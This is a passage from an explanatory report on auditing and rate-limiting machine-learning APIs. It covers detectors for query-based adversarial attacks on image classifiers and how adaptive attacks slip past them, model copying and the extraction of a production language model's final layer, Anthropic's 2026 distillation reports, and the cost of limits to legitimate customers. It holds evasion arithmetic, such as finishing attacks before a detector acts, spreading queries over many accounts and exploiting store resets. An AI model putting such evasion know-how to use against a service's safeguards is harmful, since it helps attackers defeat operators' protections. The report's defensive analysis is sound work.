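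The difference was larger against the adaptive attacks from 2023. Averaged over the datasets, these succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight, 87.72% against PIHA and 4.08% against QPA. Two attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against QPA 18% and 20% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that on some images these attacks finish within ten queries, which is too few for QPA to detect because it only examines groups of more than about 15.

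They also tested four attacks at once, some of them adaptive. QPA flagged 97% of the attack queries when all four targeted the same picture and 94% when they targeted different ones. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, QPA wrongly flagged 0.23%, Blacklight 31.68% and PIHA 23.66%. Blacklight's developers had measured only 1.74% on their own video frames, or about 7.3% with exact duplicates included. An operator whose customers send video should therefore test the detector on those customers' frames.

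QPA clears its store every 24 hours to save memory. The researchers estimate that an attack slow enough to avoid detection between resets would take 333 days, which they consider impractical. They divided the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20.2 queries that QPA needs on average to detect one. But the estimate is much lower for shorter attacks. On ImageNet, Square Attack took 346 queries without a defence and QPA detected it after 17.8, which gives 19 days. The same calculation gives four days for SurFree on CIFAR-10. An operator should do this calculation for the shortest attack that works, including attacks that use a surrogate, and clear the store less often if the result is too low.

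Ali and colleagues retested QPA on 200 ImageNet pictures. Square Attack succeeded only 1% of the time under an ℓ2 limit, which fits the original results. Under an ℓ∞ limit with ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 32.5% of the pictures, although QPA flagged 98.1% of its queries. The ℓ∞ test was fair because QPA's developers had not restricted their claims to ℓ2 limits, although they used ℓ2 limits for five of the six attacks in their original tests.

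QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. Most of the successes probably came before QPA had enough queries to form a group, since Square Attack needed a median of only 11 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 at the same ε. Flagging hundreds of queries from failed attacks doesn't undo those successes. With attacks adapted to the detector, the success rate at this ε rose to as much as 67.5%.

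### Testing whether the scores change steadily

The two-phase detector by Lee and colleagues, from June 2026, adds a second test to clear the many innocent customers that a similarity test will flag. The first phase works much like Blacklight, but it rounds colour values more coarsely and partly at random. It groups similar queries into sequences and passes any sequence of at least 15 queries to the second phase.

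The second phase tracks the probability that the model gives the first picture's label, say "tabby cat", on each later query in the sequence. An attack uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so this probability should show a pattern over time. The researchers expect no such pattern when ordinary customers send similar pictures. An operator can use this test even if the API returns only labels, because the model still computes the probabilities.

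To look for a pattern, the detector applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. If n is the number of scores and rₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, the test computes

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)],

where h is the largest gap considered. A large Q is unlikely if the scores have no correlation over time.

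Suppose the probability of "tabby cat" falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.66 over 15 queries, giving a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring scores. With h = 1, Q is 15 × 17 × 0.64/14 = 11.7. A value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time. The detector flags any sequence for which this chance is below 2.5%, so it flags this one. If the scores jumped around and the correlation were only 0.1, Q would be 0.18 and the detector would clear the sequence.

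The test will flag some sequences from innocent customers. At this setting it should flag about 2.5% of sequences with no real correlation, and Lee and colleagues measured 2%. It may also flag customers who send pictures whose scores really do change steadily, such as frames of a car driving towards a camera or one photograph at increasing levels of compression.

The main experiment used five attacks, including Square Attack and HopSkipJump. The researchers inserted the first 50 queries of each attack into a stream of 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They ran Blacklight with its default settings and again with settings they had tuned for accuracy.

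| | Default Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average detection rate | 0.91 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, average false positive rate | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, average detection rate | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, average false positive rate | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two-phase detector has the highest detection rate, and its false positive rate on ImageNet is far below that of default Blacklight. Tuned Blacklight has fewer false positives but misses almost half of the attack queries. The comparison should plot each detector's detection rate against its false positive rate, because Blacklight might have caught some of the queries it missed if it had been tuned to accept a false positive rate of 0.06.

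The meaning of 0.06 is also unclear, because the paper defines the false positive rate in two ways. In this experiment, it is the share of flagged queries that did not belong to an attack. In a later one, it is the share of innocent sequences that were flagged. If the detector flags all 50 attack queries in a stream with 7,000 ordinary ones, a rate of 0.06 under the first definition means that it also flags about three ordinary queries. If 0.06 were the share of ordinary queries flagged, it would flag 420 of them.

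The paper's description of this experiment doesn't match its results either. The paper also defines the detection rate as a share of the flagged queries, so the two rates should add up to 1, but for default Blacklight on ImageNet they add up to 1.33. An operator can't work out from these results how many customers the detector would wrongly flag.

The later experiment used 100 attack sequences and 300 innocent ones, each with 50 queries. There were 100 innocent sequences of each type: random pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera stills. On both datasets, the two-phase detector flagged every attack sequence and no innocent ones. On ImageNet, Blacklight with its default settings also caught every attack, but it flagged 18 of the random sequences, 76 of the noisy ones and 96 of the camera ones. The two-phase detector had no false positives in 100 camera sequences, but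 with a sample that small, its false-positive rate on such footage could still be up to 3% at 95% confidence. The researchers also used camera stills to set the first phase's parameters, so the detector may do worse on footage from other cameras.

Lee and colleagues claim that their detector is robust to the 2023 adaptive attacks. They ran adaptive versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on 20 pictures from each dataset, with up to 50,000 queries per picture, and no attack succeeded. But with only 20 independent trials, the true success rate for either attack could still be up to about 14% at 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing no successes at a true rate of p is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.14.

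The attacks in this test may also have been too weak. On CIFAR-10 they never succeeded against default Blacklight either, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 82% for adaptive HopSkipJump and 98% for adaptive Boundary Attack against the same detector. That gap is too large to be chance, though the higher query cap in the QPA tests, 100,000, may explain part of it. If an attack fails against a detector known to be vulnerable, its failure against a new detector is little evidence that the new one is robust.

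The researchers tested only the first phase. The second phase can clear sequences that the first has flagged, but it can't flag any that the first has missed, so the complete detector will let through at least as many attack queries as the first phase alone. An attacker who knows the design would also adapt to the second phase, and this experiment doesn't test how well that phase would work against such an attacker.

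### What a sound test includes

Ali and colleagues propose that every test of such a detector measure false positives, include attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, try several realistic values of ε, repeat attacks after the store is reset, and include an adaptive attack designed for that detector. The adaptive attack made a large difference for AdvQDet. At ε = 0.05, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5% of the pictures, each time on the first query, while an attack the researchers designed for AdvQDet reached 39% after ten runs. Randomly cropping and resizing the pictures reduced this to 21.5%, so a test can also show whether a second defence helps.

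The test should also include attackers with prior knowledge. The operator can run P-RGF or Prior-OPT with the most similar public models as surrogates, and start some attacks from pictures that already fool a surrogate. These attacks are short, and both QPA and the two-phase detector need about 15 related queries before they can act, so the operator should record whether each attack succeeded before the first rejection. People who didn't design the detector should also try to break it.

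Each attack should run from one account and then from several, with its queries mixed into ordinary traffic. If detection drops when the attack uses ten accounts, the audit probably depends on each account's separate history. The test should run long enough for the store to reset at least once.

For ordinary traffic, the operator should replay the API's own log in its original order, because shuffling would break up the bursts of similar queries that real customers send. The operator should report false positives per query and per account, and separately for customers who send the most similar pictures.

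The number of trials needed depends on what the operator wants to claim. The table shows how high the true success rate could be, at 95% confidence, if no attack succeeds in the trials.

| Pictures attacked without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These numbers hold only if the pictures are independent, so 299 attacks on one picture don't count as 299 trials. They also apply only to the attack used in the test. A stronger attack could have a much higher success rate, no matter how many trials the operator runs with a weaker one.

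Finally, a test should measure how many queries an attacker makes per success, including those used in failed attacks. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the adaptive attacks sometimes defeated default Blacklight on ImageNet. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of the pictures, and its successful attacks took 23,075 queries on average, about the same as the 20,000–24,000 it needs without a defence. But if each failed attack used its full 50,000 queries, the attacker made about 116,000 queries per success. Boundary Attack succeeded on 55% of the pictures, and its successful attacks took 41,073 queries on average. On the same assumption, that is about 82,000 queries per success, compared with 30,000–35,000 without a defence.

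Blacklight multiplied the queries needed per success by about five for HopSkipJump and about two and a half for Boundary Attack, but it stopped neither attack. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker using HopSkipJump with one account would need about 116 days per success, compared with about 22 without Blacklight. With fifty accounts, the attacker would need a little over two days even against Blacklight.

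## Limits and audits on language-model services

A hosted language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. It handles both as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write an answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and repeats. Attacks that measure slopes by making tiny changes to an image, such as raising a colour value by 0.001, don't directly apply to text because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount.

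Ordinary traffic also differs. A company that sorts its support emails with a language model may send thousands of queries a day, so a limit of 1,000 would shut it out. Many legitimate queries also repeat much of earlier ones, because chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If all messages and answers are equally long, 60% of the third query repeats the second, and about 90% of the tenth repeats the ninth. Blacklight flags a query when more than half of its fingerprint matches, so it would probably flag this conversation from the third query on.

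Query counts are also less informative, because prompts vary widely in length. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that recovers the settings a service uses to pick each token. It takes up to about 400,000 queries, but at five tokens each they cost only $0.80 to $40, depending on the model. An operator needs to limit both queries and tokens, because a token limit alone would barely affect this attack, and someone who sends a few enormous prompts could stay within most query limits.

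Some users try to defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent actors continuously test the safeguards on its Claude models. Some attempts take many queries, so monitoring across queries can reveal attempts that checking each query alone would miss. Another common aim is to copy the model's abilities, which calls for a different kind of audit.

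### Copying a model step by step

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) outlines the usual procedure for copying a model. The copier collects inputs, either synthetic or real data similar to the target's, sends them to the target and records the answers. The copier then trains a new model on these pairs, treating the target's answers as correct. If the target answers "Paris", training makes the copy more likely to answer "Paris" too. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Unauthorised distillation is doing this to another company's model against that company's terms.

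Someone copying a model may want accuracy, which means the copy does a particular task as well as the target, or fidelity, which means it gives the same answers as the target on every input, including the target's mistakes. A competitor who wants a good coding model needs only accuracy, while someone who wants a surrogate for attacking the target benefits from fidelity.

Bans are also less effective against copying a model than against attacking a single photograph. An attacker banned after 50 queries may have gained nothing useful, but a copier can still train on the 50 answers.

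An early study, *Can't Steal?* (2022), describes copying an image encoder, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Training the original on the small CIFAR-10 images took 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $58.68. Copying it took 0.62 hours and cost $11.83, and the copy did about as well on later tasks. About $10 of the copying cost went to some 10,000 queries and less than $2 to training, assuming prices of $1 per 1,000 queries and $2.93 an hour for the processor.

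### How priors make copying cheaper

A simplified calculation shows what a prior is worth to a copier. Suppose the copier has N candidate models, one of which always gives the target's answers, and rules out every candidate that disagrees with an answer. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs survives n random queries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most N × e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the copier needs

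n = [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

If 1,000 unknown yes-or-no settings distinguish the candidates, then N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and getting the error below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 69,600 queries. A prior that leaves only 100 settings unknown reduces this to about 7,200. Real networks have far too many parameters for the formula to give a useful count, but it shows why a copier benefits from starting with a model that has already learned most of what the target has learned.

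*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. The copier started from BERT, a public language model that already represents English well. Collecting the training and test answers cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the paper puts the cost of copying at under $300.

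Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a version of BERT. Cohere had published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and outsiders could tell from the tokenizer's type which model Cohere had started from. The paper therefore recommends building commercial embedding models on a starting model that outsiders can't guess.

Cohere had also published its model's embeddings for several public text collections. Anyone could download these and train on them without querying the model, so neither a query limit nor an audit would apply. An operator estimating the cost of copying a model should leave out the answers that are already public.

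A general language model is harder to copy in full, but an attacker who already has a good model may want to copy only one ability, such as writing code. They can use their queries for that ability and rely on their own model for grammar and general knowledge.

### Recovering one layer of a production model

Copying a model normally produces one that behaves like the target but has different parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered actual parameters from OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

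A language model condenses a prompt into h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W that turns them into l raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden numbers.

The vocabulary is much larger than h, so every list of logits is a combination of the same h lists, the columns of W. Once someone has collected more than h lists of logits, the new ones are combinations of the old. Counting the independent lists gives h. The lists also determine W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

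The APIs returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens (logit bias). By combining the two features, a customer could learn about four logits per query. Finding the model's hidden dimension, h, takes slightly more than h prompts and slightly more than h logits for each prompt. That is about h²/4 queries, or about 262,000 for OpenAI's ada model, where h = 1,024. Recovering the whole layer takes about h × l/4 queries, where l is the vocabulary size, or about 13 million for a vocabulary of about 50,000. The reported query counts are upper limits and fit these estimates.

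| Model | Queries to find h | Cost | Queries for the whole layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (h = 1,024) | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage (h = 2,048) | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

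Twenty million queries cost $4 at ada's prices, but one account sending 1,000 a day would need up to 55 years to make them. The researchers didn't carry out the last step on the GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the hidden dimensions.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers use logit bias or see log probabilities, but not both in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Their best method without log probabilities still worked, but needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would prevent the attack altogether, but some customers use logit bias to control the form of the model's answers.

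The researchers also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. Like the per-input limit for images, this works only if the operator counts queries from all accounts together, which requires a shared record of what users send.

The paper identifies no immediate practical harm in someone knowing this one layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to the others. The attack mostly shows how much two harmless-looking features can reveal when combined. The paper leaves open whether it is more dangerous than ordinary distillation.

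### Auditing the mix of queries

Near-duplicate detection flags users who repeatedly submit almost the same input. Someone training a copy of the model has no reason to do this, since a prompt almost identical to an earlier one adds little useful training data. They can send a million different prompts without any near-duplicates among them.

*PRADA* (2018) therefore examines the distribution of an account's queries. The detector measures how far new queries are from earlier ones and tests whether these distances follow a bell curve, as its developers expect from ordinary customers. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that it uses the Shapiro–Wilk test. With the distances sorted from smallest to largest, the test computes

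W = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² / [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the mean distance and the a's are fixed weights that make W close to 1 for a bell curve. (This W has nothing to do with the matrix above.) Five distances of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 give 0.99. An attacker who mixes ordinary pictures with slightly altered copies might produce distances of 1, 1, 2, 10 and 11, which give 0.76. PRADA flags the account when W falls below a threshold.

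The PRADA test works well when a copier repeatedly alters a few starting images. It fails against KnockoffNets, a copying attack that sends natural images from another dataset. In *D-ADD*'s tests, which included sending small photographs from CIFAR-100 to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the distances between queries didn't stand out enough for PRADA to work. PRADA's developers also concede that an adaptive attacker can evade it, though they estimate that this takes several times as many queries.

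They add that the detector needs an accurate description of ordinary traffic, which is hard to get for a language model. A customer who sends the same instruction with 50,000 different product reviews looks more suspicious on almost any statistical test than one who chats about recipes, though both may be legitimate. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most defences against copying assume that the copier's queries lie outside the target's normal data. A copier with good public data can make that assumption false.

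### What an audit can achieve in theory

Whatever statistic an audit uses, it can only exploit differences between the copier's queries and everyone else's. If the operator flags an account solely on the content of its queries, then

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that copiers and ordinary customers produce any given set of query histories. If the copier's queries have the same distribution as a customer's, TV is zero. An audit that wrongly flags 0.1% of customers then flags at most 0.1% of copiers.

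When a copier's prompts differ from ordinary ones, the difference is more useful to an audit that has more of the account's history. Suppose the prompts are independent and the only difference is that 60% of a copier's prompts are about programming, compared with 50% of ordinary prompts. The best possible audit then counts each account's programming prompts and flags accounts with unusually many. The table assumes a false positive rate of about 0.1% per account.

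| Prompts the audit can examine together | Share of copiers it flags |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

With ten prompts, the audit can flag an account only if all ten are about programming, which happens by chance to one customer in 1,024. A copier who sends ten prompts from each of 100 accounts is very hard to detect by auditing each account separately. If the operator can link the accounts, auditing all 1,000 prompts together makes the copier obvious.

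An audit of this kind also takes time, and the copier trains on whatever the service answers in the meantime. *QUEEN* (2024) ties the error that a copy can achieve to the number of sensitive queries the defender answers honestly. After that number, the defender starts returning altered probabilities:

returned answer = 2 × the copy's prediction − honest answer.

Suppose the service's unaltered probability for a label is 80% and the copy currently predicts 60%. Training on the unaltered answer would push the copy's prediction up by an amount proportional to the 20-point gap. The formula instead returns 40%, so training pushes the prediction down by the same amount. The defender has to guess what the copy would predict. If there are only two classes, a wrongly suspected customer who received this 40% answer would get the wrong label.

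A copier can try to reconstruct the unaltered answers, and *QUEEN* cites a lower bound on the error of any such reconstruction. But *D-ADD* points out that altering probabilities gives almost no protection if the top label stays correct, because the copier can train on labels alone. The operator of a chatbot that returns only text would have to make the text itself less useful for training.

There is still little general theory. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes the trade-off between a model's usefulness to customers and its usefulness to someone copying it, but leaves theoretical bounds for different loss functions to future work. In 2025, *MISLEADER* still described the theoretical analysis of such defences as limited. The inequality above also covers only the content of queries, although operators have other information about an account.

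### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges (each roughly one query) to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says all three focused on the abilities that set Claude apart, which it identifies as reasoning with tools and writing code.

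In June, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter accusing Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Music Business Worldwide reports in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts Alibaba's new total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai.

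The last column of the table can be calculated from the others. All the remaining figures are Anthropic's claims.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
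| Moonshot, ten days | about 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 a day |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 a day |

All of the daily averages are below 1,000 queries per account. Some accounts must have sent more than the average, but a daily limit of 1,000 would probably have inconvenienced these campaigns without stopping them. It would also have been far too low for many paying customers.

Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. IP addresses and request metadata helped Anthropic attribute each campaign, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the firm's published product plans.

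Prompts provided another signal. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The coordination matters because an honest business may also send one instruction 50,000 times, but normally from its own account.

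Prompts are less informative in two of the later cases. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and trained on its answers. If so, the prompts came from people with real tasks, which is close to the case where TV is zero, and the operator has to rely mostly on links between accounts.

Anthropic says it responded by disrupting the campaigns, building detectors for coordinated accounts and for prompts that collect training data, and sharing technical details with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up programmes that most fraudulent accounts had come through. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

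Anthropic's own figures suggest that these measures didn't keep the accused firms out. The company attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and over 23 million between May and July. For DeepSeek, the count went from 150,000 to more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Alibaba's two totals overlap, but if Anthropic counted both the same way, at least 122 million exchanges came after the period covered by the June letter. Better detection could explain part of these increases.

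The February report includes one success. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so the campaign was evidently still running.

### Replies and independent evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes a rebuttal from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who wasn't speaking for Alibaba. He calls distillation a common industry technique and says the accusations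 are meant to hold back Chinese AI. Neither point addresses whether the accounts existed or who ran them. Anthropic's September report also named SenseTime.

Other American developers make similar claims. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a 12 February letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms reached its models through third-party routers and resellers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models. These accounts make it more likely that the practice is real, but all three companies compete with the firms they accuse.

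In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies advise developers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and business-scale traffic. They also recommend sharing information with cloud providers and resellers, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

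An advisory from three agencies carries more weight than a competitor's blog post, but its claims are hard to check from outside, and at least one is puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have counted later updates to DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake.

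The benefit of the copying is even less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", although the company can't quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' nor Anthropic's disclosures measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on distillation.

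## What limits and audits cost legitimate users

A new account that goes straight to maximum usage may belong to someone copying the model, or to a start-up that has just launched its product. Nearly all of an API's traffic is usually legitimate, so a detector with a small error rate can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose an API receives a million queries a day and 0.1% of them are part of attacks. A detector flags every attack query but also 1% of the legitimate ones. It then raises 1,000 true alarms and 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

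More generally, if π is the share of queries that belong to attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

The table gives this share for a detector that catches every attack query.

| False positive rate | Attacks are 1% of queries | Attacks are 0.1% | Attacks are 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.37% (Blacklight on a million ImageNet pictures) | 73% | 21% | 0.3% |
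| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.04% (QPA) | 96% | 71% | 2% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA on traffic in which 1% of queries belonged to attacks. If only one query in 100,000 belonged to an attack, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Operators rarely know how common attacks are, but they can estimate what share of alarms are real attacks by reviewing a random sample. If 20 of 200 sampled alarms are real attacks, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%.

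Reviewing 10,990 alarms a day at two minutes each would take 366 hours, or the working day of about 46 people. Grouping alarms that belong to the same incident reduces the work. *SweepSketch* (2026), for example, describes a detector for floods of network traffic aimed at many addresses at once. On eight hours of harmless traffic, the detector raised 1,164 raw alarms, all about one block of addresses. Requiring confirmation and pausing after each alarm reduced these to 44 alarms in ten episodes. Model queries may not cluster in the same way, and an attack that takes 63 queries could finish before the detector has confirmed anything.

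### Customers whose queries look like attacks

Hooda and colleagues point out that similarity detectors rely on ordinary pictures being different enough to tell apart. Several kinds of customer submit pictures every day that are too similar for this.

| Traffic | Why the pictures are so alike | What sets it apart from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Security-camera frames | The background stays the same | Frames arrive at a steady rate, whatever the API answers |
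| Burst photographs | A phone takes ten pictures in a second | The pictures often arrive together, before the customer has seen an answer |
| Product images | A shop photographs one shoe in ten colours | The groups are small, and the customer sends many of them |
| Software tests | Developers resend the same pictures after each change to their code | Most are exact duplicates |
| Robustness research | The researcher adds noise or blur on purpose | Often nothing in the queries |

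Lee and colleagues tested innocent sequences from two of these cases, camera stills and noisy copies of one picture. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight with its default settings flagged all 100 camera sequences and 97 of the 100 noisy ones. Tuning the settings removed every false alarm, but Blacklight then caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. The two-phase detector avoided this trade-off in the same small test.

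Robustness research is the hardest legitimate use to accommodate, because a researcher who runs Square Attack to measure a model's weaknesses sends the same queries as a criminal who runs it to exploit them. An audit of the queries alone cannot tell the two apart, so the operator has to know who the researcher is.

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still flag most of the queries from some legitimate customers. Suppose camera companies send 1% of an API's legitimate queries, and the detector flags 90% of theirs but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 1%, as in the first example, but the camera companies receive about 8,990 of the 9,980 daily false alarms. The service is unusable for them, even though most other customers hardly notice the audit. The operator should therefore rank customers by the share of their queries that the detector flags,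 and contact the highest-ranked ones before turning on automatic rejection.

### Who loses from a query limit

OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for limiting queries: to prevent abuse such as flooding the API, to share access fairly and to manage server load. In late September 2026, the company based each customer's maximum monthly spending on how much the customer had already paid.

| Tier | Already paid | Monthly usage limit |
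|---|---|---|
| Free | nothing | $100 |
| 1 | $5 | $100 |
| 2 | $50 | $500 |
| 3 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $250 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

OpenAI appears to have since replaced these with three paid tiers (Build, Launch and Grow), which also depend on total credit purchases. According to a vendor's blog post by Cable (2026), *OpenAI API Rate Limits*, a new organisation on the Build tier can send 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute to the flagship models. After $500 in credit purchases, it can send 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute.

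Limits as high as 5,000 queries a minute do little to protect a model from query-based attacks, because an attack that needs 1,117 queries would take about 13 seconds. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would slow the attack down, but customers used to sending thousands of queries a minute would reach it within a minute.

Small developers lose most when rate limits depend on how much a customer spends. Willison reports in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, while the highest tier stayed at 40 million. The highest tier's limit went from more than 1,300 times the lowest tier's to 80 times. In the forum thread *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a developer complained that at 30,000 tokens a minute even single calls could fail, and that customers could have to pay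 for the failed work.

How an operator counts queries also affects which users its limits disrupt. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects instead of individual users, so one employee's faulty script can block a whole team. Failed requests count towards the limit per minute, so a program that keeps resending a rejected query can make the problem worse.

OpenAI also limits how fast traffic can grow. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute, the company recommends increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, growing from one million to ten million would take about an hour and a half. A news site can't plan for a major story that far ahead, so it may get errors even when it is within its other limits. Large customers can pay to avoid some of this. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprise customers extra capacity beyond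 their rate limits, except for batch jobs.

Batch users need large numbers of answers but can often wait for them. A museum that wants to label 50,000 photographs would need 50 days at 1,000 queries a day. OpenAI handles this by giving batch jobs a separate queue with its own limits. An operator of an image classifier could do the same and return all the answers together the next morning, so the museum would wait only one night. A Square Attack of 63 queries would take 63 nights, because each query depends on the previous answer. Someone copying the model would also wait only one night, because they can choose all the inputs in advance.

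Operators can estimate how a limit would affect legitimate users before introducing it by applying it to several months of old logs. They should count the customers who would have reached the limit, the queries it would have rejected and how long those customers would have waited. Counting only customers can be misleading. If 2% of them would have reached the limit but they send 60% of the queries, the limit could affect most of the service's use.

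### What customers lose with the scores

Without confidence scores, customers can't tell which answers the model is least sure of. Suppose a company classifies 10,000 photographs, the model gets 500 wrong, and staff have time to check 1,000 by hand. With scores, they can check the 1,000 least certain answers, which might include 400 of the errors. If they see only labels, they have to choose at random and would find about 50. Operators can run this comparison on their own labelled photographs to measure how many more errors customers would find with scores.

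Customers also use scores to choose a threshold. A photo site might block a picture automatically at 99.9% and send it to a moderator at 99%. If the API rounds to two decimals, a score of 1.00 could mean anything from 99.5% upwards, so the site can't apply its 99.9% threshold. Customers also can't check the model's calibration, meaning whether about 80% of answers scored 80% are correct.

Some methods of explaining a prediction need the scores from many similar queries. One method is to cover a small part of the picture, measure how far the score falls, and repeat this for every part. With 16-pixel tiles, the cat photograph has 14 × 14 = 196 parts, so the explanation takes 197 queries, including one for the original. Each tile changes only about 1% of the windows that Blacklight uses for its fingerprints, so the detector would flag nearly all of these queries. An operator that wants to offer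 such explanations can compute them on its own servers, bypassing the audit.

Outside researchers face a similar problem. A researcher might want to know whether a classifier makes more mistakes on pictures of one group of people than another. If the error rates are 5% and 7%, the researcher needs about 2,200 pictures per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from labels alone. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, those 4,400 queries take more than four days. With confidence scores, the researcher could detect from fewer pictures that the model is consistently less certain about one group.

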